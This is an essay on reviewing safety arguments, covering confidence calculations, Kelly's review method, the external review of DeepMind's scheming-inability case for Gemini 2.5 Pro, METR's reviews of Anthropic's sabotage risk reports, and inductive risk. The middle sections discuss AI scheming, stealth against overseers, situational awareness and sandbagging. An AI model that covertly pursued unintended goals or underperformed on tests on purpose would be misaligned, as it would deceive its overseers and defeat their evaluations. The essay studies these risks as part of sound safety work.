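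In another group of examples, a claim rests on many subclaims. Several methods still give high confidence in the claim when 19 out of 20 subclaims have strong support and one has almost none. In the furnace case, these methods could give high confidence because there is good evidence about 19 minor hazards, even if there is none about explosions.

The result can also depend on how the author divides the argument. An average of two subclaims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because engineers who split a set of tests into ten should have less confidence in each part. Their objection applies to tests, but not to a hazard that happens to have ten varieties. A better answer is to weight the subclaims so that the ten parts together count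 for as much as the original did, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

### Logic first, probability second

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these methods fail because they use one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure its strength. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check the logic and resolve the defeaters, and they calculate probabilities only for a case that has passed. No reviewer would accept a list of hazards that is 99.99% likely to be incomplete, so the case would never reach the calculation. Their method also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, and it gives much more sensible figures of 76.5%, 89.9% and 0.009% for the three versions of the hazard example.

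This deals with the extreme examples but not with the accumulation of small doubts. Reviewers could reasonably accept each of 100 premises with probability 0.99 and pass the whole case, even though at least one premise is probably false.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence with the product and the sum of doubts, but in 2025 they stopped recommending either for general use. Both give very low figures for large arguments and largely ignore how the argument fits together. Deleting a whole branch of evidence even raises the result, because there is then less to doubt. Their new method asks why a claim has several subclaims and chooses a formula accordingly. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, they get these results:

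| Assumption about the subclaims | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how their errors are related | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | 0.85 |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 0.997 |

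The third row uses extra estimates of how likely each subclaim is if the earlier ones are true. The range is wide, so an author who picks the wrong assumption can make a weak case look excellent.

Averaging confidence across subclaims can overstate the probability that all of them are true. In one of their examples, a first hazard accounts for 60% of the concern, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%, and confidence in the corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a reasonable measure of how much of the concern the engineers have dealt with, but the probability that all three subclaims are true is at most 80%. If there are 100 equally important subclaims, each with 99% confidence, the average is 99%, but the probability that all are true may be only 37%. A reviewer who used the average as P(A) in the formula from *Probing the Improbable* could badly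 underestimate the risk.

The new method can also produce an odd result of the kind that Graydon and Holloway looked for. In the example of unreachable code, tests and automated analysis together give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the engineers are only 90% confident that the two methods are independent enough, and multiply to get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the tests alone. If the methods turn out to share a weakness, the engineers lose the benefit of combining them but still have the tests, which the calculation counts as worth nothing in that case.

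In a revised version of *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still present the method as a supplement to their main criteria, logic and the search for defeaters. They want to use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth its cost.

Other researchers are trying to represent ignorance separately from doubt. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses Subjective Logic, in which an assessor divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An assessor who knows nothing about a gas valve would put everything under uncertainty, while one who knows that half of such valves fail would divide the opinion evenly between belief and disbelief. A single probability might be 0.5 in both cases. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence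 updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the idea to systems in operation, so that confidence can change as new data arrive. Bloomfield and Rushby had already objected to earlier methods of this type because they mix the question of whether an argument is sound with how strong it is.

The probabilities used in these calculations are also a problem. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as a panel of experts to estimate them, which they argue makes the estimates reproducible and potentially more transparent. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and copies of one model are likely to make the same errors.

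Many practitioners remain unconvinced that doubt about an argument can be quantified. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2025 study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber in which participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". There are historical reasons for caution about both numerical and verbal estimates. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, a misunderstanding that a number could have prevented.

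Researchers could test these methods on claims they can check later, such as whether a program contains unreachable code. If a method assigns 95% confidence to many such claims, about 95% of them should be true. A bad result would be a strong reason not to use the method for claims about catastrophes, where there are too few failures to count, although a good result would not prove that it works there.

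## How does a reviewer test a safety argument in practice?

In 2007 Tim Kelly, one of the developers of Goal Structuring Notation, published a step-by-step method for reviewing safety arguments, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club later included in its standard for the notation. The method addresses the problem that reviewers often have to dig the argument out of a long document before they can assess it, which *LLMs as Judges*, following Kelly, calls "industrial archaeology". The safety case for an air traffic control system, for example, may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. After searching through so much material, reviewers may comment only on the presentation and not on the argument itself.

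### The four stages of a review

Kelly's stages run from the easiest to the hardest:

| Stage | What the reviewer does | What it might reveal about the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the argument | Finds the claims, the evidence and the links between them | It is unclear which claim the valve tests support |
| Check its form | Looks for circular arguments, claims without support and evidence without a clear role | The claim about gas build-up has no evidence at all |
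| Check that it is fully expressed | Looks for ambiguous wording and unexplained context | "Shut down" has two meanings |
| Criticise it | Asks whether the premises are convincing enough, and looks for defeaters | The furnace leaks carbon monoxide |

Only the check of form is purely logical, and a reviewer could do it without knowing anything about furnaces. Understanding the argument and checking its wording are about meaning. Criticism is about substance and requires the most knowledge of the system. The standard lists six things to consider at this stage: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. A reviewer of the furnace case might ask whether the tests covered a slow rise in temperature, or whether two sets of records depend on the same thermometer.

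Kelly's check of form is weaker than a check of validity. The furnace argument would pass Kelly's check even without the premise that there are no other hazards, because it isn't circular and every claim has support. A reviewer who follows Kelly's method would have to notice the missing premise while criticising the argument, but one who requires deductive steps can find it while checking the form.

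### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

One of the most detailed public reviews of an AI safety case concerns a case by the AI company Google DeepMind. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues published the case in 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. This kind of argument avoids the harder task of showing that the model has the right goals.

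The review is by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. As they describe it, the argument has this shape:

1. To cause severe harm where DeepMind uses it, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
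3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

A misaligned model has goals its developers did not intend. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge.

Let H stand for "the model could cause severe harm", S for "it has the stealth" and A for "it has the awareness". If A means the same thing in both premises, the form is

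H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

This form is valid. By the first premise, a model that could cause severe harm would have both abilities, and the second premise rules that out. Similarly, someone who lacks either the key or the code cannot open a safe that requires both.

DeepMind needed to show only that the model lacked one of the two abilities, but it tested for both. The second set of tests gives some protection against a mistake in the first, but neither set helps if the argument's first premise is false.

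### How the reviewers worked

Barrett's team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case before. They had little contact with DeepMind. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its top claim before the project started, and could comment on a draft near the end.

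Each member first read the whole case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's view. The team then examined the claim's scope and drew up its own model of the system. Two members checked the logic by taking one branch of the argument each, then criticised each other's work. Others examined the evidence, read the literature that DeepMind cited, and built "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

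The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter authors' tendency to look for evidence that they are right. It is good for finding faults, but a long list of faults from such a review is weaker evidence than the same list from a neutral reader. A different team might also have produced a different list, just as Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found different faults.

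The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Bloomfield, had helped create. Some of their objections are therefore that DeepMind did not follow the rules of a method it had never adopted. For example, they criticize DeepMind for connecting evidence directly to claims without an argument explaining why the evidence supports them. Assurance 2.0 has a good reason to require that argument, but omitting it doesn't show that the evidence is poor. The reviewers' objections to what the claims mean and whether they are true would apply whatever method DeepMind had used.

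### Objections to the wording and structure

Barrett's team found that DeepMind had not precisely defined "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". The reviewers could not test the top-level claim without a definition of severe harm, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Whether DeepMind, its reviewers or society should set that threshold is partly a moral question.

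The vague terms could also make the argument invalid. The first premise is about "basic" situational awareness and the second is about "sufficient" situational awareness. If "sufficient" means more than "basic", a model could have basic awareness but not sufficient awareness, and both premises could be true even if the model has everything it needs to cause severe harm. This would be the same mistake as using "shut down" in two senses. DeepMind probably meant the same thing by both words, and a single definition would remove the problem.

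The top claim was also broader than the argument for it. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text was mostly about severe harm through scheming. In the abstract, DeepMind more cautiously called the models "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. If so, the claim depends much more on oversight than a reader might expect from a paper about what a model cannot do.

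The case was also unclear about which system the claim covered. A deployed AI system includes instructions, memory, tools and people who check its work, and the reviewers' model of it had 11 components. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one of these, the language model. The claim applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. A reviewer would need much more confidence in the claim if it covered all of Google.

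The reviewers objected to the "or" in the second premise too. In their view, a model with only one of the two abilities might still cause severe harm, so DeepMind should show that the model lacks both. The revised argument would be

H → (S ∨ A)

¬S ∧ ¬A

therefore ¬H

This argument is also valid. Its first premise is easier to defend, because it requires only that a harmful model have at least one of the abilities, but its second is harder to defend, because the model must lack both. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%, while the chance that it lacks both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The change reduces doubt about how harm happens but increases doubt about test results. That seems worthwhile if researchers can improve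 tests more easily than they can settle what severe harm requires.

### Counter-examples to the first premise

DeepMind supported the requirement for stealth by comparing AI models to human employees. It argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at avoiding notice, and that AI models would need the same skill if they faced oversight at least as strong. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for the premise about people, but Barrett's team found only a short paragraph, which they called an intuitive analogy.

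One counter-example is enough to refute a premise that something cannot happen, and the reviewers offered two main ones:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the UK economy alone at up to £2.3 billion.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

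Nobody had to hide anything for the CrowdStrike outage or Knight Capital's loss to happen. The outage clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, so it refutes the premise as worded. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it isn't a counter-example.

Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paper is mainly about deliberate harm by a model. DeepMind could reply that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm on purpose, even if it doesn't stop every accident. The reviewers briefly mention a third case that bears on this reply. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders deliberately made huge unauthorised bets and hid them. Whether he needed "top human-level stealth" to do this depends on what the phrase means.

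DeepMind would therefore have to replace its premise with a narrower one about deliberate harm, and narrow the top claim to match. The counter-examples don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, since an argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion.

The reviewers also read the papers that DeepMind had cited as expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. They concluded that the papers show situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but not that any particular level is the minimum for severe harm. One of the papers, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness, which a check of the argument's form could not have revealed.

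### How strongly the tests support the claims

For each claim about the model's abilities, Barrett's team asked, as in Good's measure, whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They used verbal grades because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
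| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in actual use | Weak | Weak |

The evidence is weaker for claims about the deployed system than for claims about the test results. A model might fail a test of situational awareness because it lacks awareness, or because it gives up too early or is bad at using tools. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over time through a system's memory.

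There was also less evidence than the number of tests suggested. DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others counted weakly against it.

"Weak" here means that the results gave little reason to believe the claim, not that the claim was likely to be false. Because DeepMind's argument needs the model to lack only one of the abilities, two weak results could add up to a stronger one if the two sets of tests could go wrong only for unrelated reasons. But a model might do badly on both because the testers failed to bring out its full abilities, or because it was "sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). DeepMind had acknowledged both possibilities.

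The two team members who did the grading found it useful because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they reported that the grades themselves were "not directly useful". The team recommended grading only if time allows. Separating claims about the tests from claims about the deployed system seems more useful, and a reviewer could do this without grades.

### What the review could and could not settle

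Barrett's team listed 20 defeaters when it checked the logic, and marked half of them as ones DeepMind had already noted. For instance, DeepMind had acknowledged that its comparison group of humans was very small. The team praised DeepMind for being open about the weaknesses of its case, but complained that it left these doubts unresolved without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

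How serious this is depends on what the case was for, which the reviewers couldn't establish. The public description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that the case played some part in the decision to release the model. But DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, which suggests a research project. The reviewers applied the standards they thought right for a deployment decision. If the case was only research, DeepMind's not publishing a full analysis of hazards is a much smaller fault.

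The review came late, which limited its value for decisions about this model. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, and the review appeared almost a year after the case. The review might have been quicker, because the reviewers noticed many of the main problems during their first independent reading. They wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing information. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing information DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the system.

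### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had much better access when it reviewed risk reports by the AI company Anthropic. In the first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic stated the report's purpose, describing it as practice for obligations that the company might take on in future.

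Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen drafts of the report both with and without the passages Anthropic withheld from the public.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied a revised version on 3 March, and METR reviewed both versions and described how its two reviews differed. According to the full review, METR saw five passages withheld from the public and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR could also use its own measurements of what Anthropic's models can do. METR (2026) also wrote an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

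This access solves some of the problems that Barrett's team faced. A reviewer who doesn't know what "internal deployment" means can ask, and a developer can correct an unclear claim before it publishes the final version. But outsiders can't check a judgement that depends on withheld passages, so they have to trust METR, whereas anyone can read DeepMind's published safety case and decide whether the objections to it are fair. METR also had to trust Anthropic. When METR announced its 2025 review, it wrote that it had assumed good faith in many of Anthropic's answers and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

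Reviewers also need to be free to publish what they find. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, some earlier agreements required METR to submit certain reports to companies for approval. The several companies in the new project had no right of approval over the joint report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, but adds that the project was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

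### Can language models review safety cases?

Four person-months is a lot of expert time when companies release new models every few months, so it would help if language models could do some of the work. *LLMs as Judges* tested whether they can, using Kelly's four stages. The researchers converted the diagrams from four published cases into structured text and asked four language models to review each case, one stage at a time. The cases covered a lane-keeping system for cars, part of a self-driving system, a pump that gives patients pain relief, and a messaging server.

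The researchers tried three kinds of instructions. The simplest described the stage and asked for a review. The second also broke the task into steps, including describing each problem and suggesting a repair. The third added an example review written by a person. They ran every combination five times, which gave 4 models × 4 cases × 4 stages × 3 kinds of instructions × 5 runs, or 960 reviews.

One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were. The step-by-step instructions helped every model. DeepSeek-R1 did best, and its average over the three ratings improved from 2.92 with the simplest instructions to 1.95 with the example. The average ratings for usefulness with the example were:

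| Model | Understanding | Form | Full expression | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

Three of the four models were clearly most useful at checking form, which ordinary software can already do quite well. A review could also be detailed without being very useful. When criticising arguments, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.10 for informativeness but only 3.00 for usefulness, where lower scores are better.

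The safety case for the medical pump includes a claim that the pump's developers have dealt with the danger of giving a patient too much of the drug, but offers no support for it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash also flagged it, but wrongly reported that a claim about giving too little of the drug had no support. The model had apparently confused the two claims, which were both labeled G3. A human reviewer would have to check each claim that a model reports as unsupported.

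The models also disagreed with each other when scoring the cases. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the 12 combinations of stage and instructions, kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine values were negative. A developer could therefore get a different verdict by choosing a different model.

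These results don't show how many serious errors the models missed, because the researchers had no agreed list of the faults in each case to compare with the reviews. No human experts reviewed the same cases under the same conditions, either. All four models were released in 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, so the ratings are a poor guide to what current models can do. A better experiment would plant known errors in good safety cases and count how many of them current models and human reviewers find. It should include errors of substance, such as a missing hazard, because those mattered most in the DeepMind case.

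### Does the person who signs understand the case?

A thorough review won't help much if the person who makes the decision doesn't understand the safety case. A good case used to be fairly strong evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that it is no longer safe to assume this, because companies work under time pressure and AI tools can produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through. The paper proposes that decision-makers should have to show what they understand.

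The proposal draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who describes understanding as a commitment to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and lets a person draw new conclusions and perhaps act on them. On this account, a manager who understands the furnace's safety case should be able to do more than repeat its top claim, such as work out what would follow if the factory changed its gas supplier.

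Elgin also allows that understanding can include "felicitous falsehoods", untrue simplifications that are close enough to the truth to be helpful. One example is the assumption that the furnace controller either works perfectly or fails at a fixed rate. Barrett and colleagues want authors to list such simplifications and explain why they are accurate enough for the decision.

The proposal adds two documents to the safety case. The "Understanding Basis" sets out why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It covers whether the argument is consistent, how it connects to evidence, which simplifications it uses, and whether it fits what people outside the project know. The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", which claims that their own understanding is sufficient. It covers four subjects:

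- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and its surroundings
- the decision and its consequences
- the reasons for considering this decision and not an alternative

For each subject, decision-makers have to show that they can follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict the effect of a change, raise objections, and say how the case would need to change to support the decision. They might have to defend the case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible computer-generated argument.

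Nobody can understand every detail of a complex system, so the statement also records what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A factory manager might not know how the flame sensor works, and may need to know only how reliable it is. But not knowing that the top claim leaves out the neighbours could change the manager's decision. When decision-makers rely on someone else's understanding, they have to explain why they trust that person.

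Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use an AI model to write their software. Four people spent 12 weeks playing experts and decision-makers, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They first considered using DeepMind's case as part of RobotCorp's own. But that case covered use inside Google, and its reviewers had put severe harm at more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The team eventually replaced the decision to use the AI model with a less critical decision to invest in better controls and gather more evidence.

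Writing the personal statements made the participants admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case themselves. This is promising, but the trial had no comparison group. Four people who spent 12 weeks discussing an ordinary safety case might have found the same gaps and changed the decision in the same way.

The team didn't try the most important part of its proposal, the tests of understanding, on anyone, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish a manager who understands a case from one who has prepared good answers. The invented company also had no real evidence about its new controls, so the team could do only a limited check of how well the argument connected to evidence, and it did not assess the remaining risk.

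A further problem in large organisations is how to judge when staff are right to trust one another, and Barrett and colleagues' proposal doesn't yet include criteria for this. A chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each could give a sensible reason for trusting the next, but a chief executive who lacks the engineers' expertise may be unable to tell whether that trust is justified.

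## Is the decision that the evidence is enough a moral one?

A regulator deciding whether a factory may run its new furnace has to ask whether the safety case's conclusion follows from its premises, how strongly the evidence supports those premises, and whether that support is enough to allow it. Moral values play no part in the first question, because who might get hurt doesn't affect whether an argument is valid.

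They seem to play no part in the strength of the evidence either. In the earlier example, 30,000 clean tests raised an assessor's belief that the furnace controller was perfect from 0.5 to about 0.95. Bayes' theorem gives the same result whether the furnace stands next to a school or in an empty field. But a regulator could reasonably accept 0.95 for the furnace in the field and require more for the one next to the school, even though the controller is the same.

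Epistemic values, such as accuracy, internal consistency and explanatory power, help people reach the truth. Philosophers distinguish them from moral, political and other non-epistemic values. According to the value-free ideal, scientists should use only epistemic values when they assess evidence. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s separated the discovery of an idea from its justification, and reserved justification for reason and evidence. Defenders of the ideal don't object to moral reasons for choosing a research topic or deciding how to use a result.

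Epistemic and moral values can be hard to separate. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, mention the argument that a commitment to feminism might lead scientists to uncover sexist bias in research and so bring them closer to the truth. The difference is clear in the case of the furnace. A reviewer who trusts a thermometer because it is accurate relies on an epistemic value, while one who accepts a weaker test because a delay would put people out of work relies on a moral one.

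### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that even a perfect scientist has to make moral judgements. He put aside the familiar points that people choose research topics for moral reasons and that scientists have human biases, because a defender of the ideal can accept both. His own argument is short:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
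2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Philosophers call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Robert Audi considered the argument perhaps the most plausible anyone had made for its conclusion.

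Rudner compared two claims from industrial quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People rightly demand much more evidence for the claim about the drug. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

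Safety engineers already work in much the same way. Graydon remarked that whether evidence is "good enough" depends on the consequence of error. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) applied experience from fields such as aircraft flight control to safety frameworks for AI. Their four key questions included "How good does it have to be?" and how criticality should affect development.

### Deriving the threshold

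Let p be the probability that the furnace is safe. Let L₁ be the loss from accepting an unsafe furnace and L₂ the loss from rejecting a safe one, each compared with making the right decision about the same furnace. If the regulator accepts the furnace, there is a probability of 1 − p that this is a mistake, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L₁. If the regulator rejects it, the expected loss is p × L₂. Accepting is better when

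(1 − p) × L₁ < p × L₂

Adding p × L₁ to both sides gives L₁ < p × (L₁ + L₂), so the regulator should accept when

p > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

Only the ratio of the losses matters:

| Loss from accepting an unsafe furnace, compared with rejecting a safe one | Threshold | Decision if p is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.50 | Accept |
| 9 times as bad | 0.90 | Accept |
| 19 times as bad | 0.95 | Either |
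| 99 times as bad | 0.99 | Reject |
| 999 times as bad | 0.999 | Reject |

Suppose two reviewers both put the probability that the furnace is safe at 0.95. They also agree about what an explosion would do to the workers and what a delay would cost the factory. The first considers accepting an unsafe furnace 9 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 from accepting and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from rejecting, and this reviewer accepts. The second considers it 99 times as bad, which raises the expected loss from accepting to 4.95, and rejects the furnace. They agree on the facts, and more tests would lead them to the same decision only by raising the probability above 0.99 or lowering it below 0.9.

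In real disputes, people often disagree about the facts behind the losses too, such as how many people work near the furnace. The comparison becomes a moral one when the losses fall on workers and neighbours who don't make the decision. If an explosion could destroy only the owner's shed, the owner could set the ratio as a matter of prudence.

Minimising the expected loss is itself a choice. A more cautious official might decide based only on the worst outcomes, choosing the option whose worst outcome is less bad. Under this "minimax" rule, the official would reject the furnace at a ratio of 9 to 1 as well as at 99 to 1, however good the evidence was, unless it amounted to certainty. The official would still have to judge which outcome is worse, and would also be judging that small probabilities of disaster should count as much as large ones.

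### Should a reviewer only report a probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. On this view, the reviewer of the furnace reports only a probability of 0.95, and the regulator supplies the loss ratio. This division of work fits the UK defence standard, which reserves judgements about tolerable risk for an "accountable person".

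His reply also helps when a reviewer doesn't know what people will do with the conclusion, which affects how bad a mistake would be. One factory might run the furnace by remote control, while another puts it in a crowded hall. A reviewer who accepts that the furnace is safe applies one threshold to both factories, but a reviewer who reports a probability lets each factory apply its own. MacGillivray makes a similar point about floods in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. Officials can respond to a flood risk by building levees, improving evacuation plans or resettling the population, and overestimating the risk has different consequences in each case.

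Even if Jeffrey's reply is right, the regulator still has to make a moral judgement. Somebody has to turn a probability of 0.95 into a yes or a no, and the derivation shows that this requires a loss ratio. Defenders of the value-free ideal generally agree, and MacGillivray even calls it "ludicrous" to suggest that risk analysis as a whole could be free of values. The dispute is over whether the reviewer also has to make a moral judgement.

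Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that scientists who report a probability of 0.95 are accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. This hypothesis could also be wrong, so they still have to make a moral judgement about whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

MacGillivray and Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, both answer that uncertainty about a probability can be combined with the probability itself. Suppose the reviewer thinks that 0.93 and 0.97 are equally likely to be right. The expected losses depend only on the average, 0.95, so the regulator's decision is the same as if the reviewer had been sure of 0.95. Schurz concludes that the regress stops at the second level at the latest. The arithmetic is correct, and Rudner's answer has another weakness. Having a degree of belief doesn't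 seem to be an act of acceptance, since people can't normally decide to be 95% confident for convenience.

Hicks and colleagues give a stronger version of Rudner's answer. A reviewer has to decide how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise a figure to give, and each choice has benefits and drawbacks. A reviewer who looks for further hazards for a week might honestly report a probability of 0.95, but after a month might have found signs of a gas leak and reported 0.7. How long the reviewer should look depends on how much harm a missed hazard would do, and to whom. A moral judgement can therefore affect the reported probability even if the reviewer never decides whether the furnace is safe enough. The regulator could instead decide how thorough the search must be, but would have to do so before anyone knew what the search would find.

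Barrett and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly have much confidence in an AI developer's argument if they cannot reproduce its subjective probabilities. A regulator who receives a probability of 0.95 from such a developer still has to decide whether to rely on it, and that decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Does careful hedging avoid the judgement?

Hicks and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Gregor Betz, who defended the value-free ideal in 2013. Betz argued that scientists can avoid the moral judgement by weakening their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. Instead of an exact probability, they can give a range or only an order of magnitude, or they can make the claim conditional on an assumption. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tells its authors how to express different degrees of uncertainty.

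The reviewer of the furnace might therefore write, "If the tests resembled normal operation and there are no other hazards, the probability that the furnace is safe is between 0.9 and 0.98." This is much less likely to be wrong than a plain statement that the furnace is safe. Betz thinks that scientists can assert some claims without any significant risk of error, and that doubting these is like doubting whether the outside world exists. Accepting such a claim, for example that coal burns, doesn't require a moral judgment about how much evidence is enough.

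Hicks and colleagues reply that a reviewer who avoids errors by saying less and qualifying it more also gives less information. A reviewer could be almost certain to be right by reporting that the probability is between 0 and 1, but the report would be worthless. The range from 0.9 to 0.98 is useful to a regulator with a loss ratio of 5 to 1, because all of it is above the regulator's threshold of 0.83. It doesn't help a regulator with a ratio of 19 to 1, whose threshold of 0.95 lies inside the range.

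The reviewer can reasonably answer that a wide range accurately reflects the evidence, and that the regulator should ask for more of it. That works when there is time, but if the regulator has to decide the next day, a reviewer who could have narrowed the range by making a plausible assumption has to weigh the harm of misleading the regulator against the harm of not helping.

Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. The review of DeepMind's safety case, for example, uses verbal grades. If a result falls between "weak" and "moderate", a reviewer who fears a reckless release more than an unnecessary delay has a reason to choose "weak".

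### Conditional advice and the L'Aquila earthquake

Schurz defends the value-free ideal but thinks a bare probability is of little use to most people. He recommends conditional advice of the form "if you value this, do that". His main example is the earthquake that struck the Italian town of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009 and killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to prison for giving the all-clear after a series of tremors. The experts maintained that they had only called the tremors normal for the area. In 2014 a higher court acquitted them and convicted only the official, who had passed the all-clear to the media.

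Schurz argues that an expert who gives an all-clear makes a decision that belongs to the residents. If the chance of a serious earthquake rises from 0.5% to 1%, a mother might want to take her children out of the house, while a farmer might prefer to stay with his animals. If the chance were 5%, Schurz would have the experts tell residents to leave if they consider the possible harm more than 20 times as bad as leaving. The figure is 20 rather than the table's 19 because leaving is equally bad whether or not the earthquake comes.

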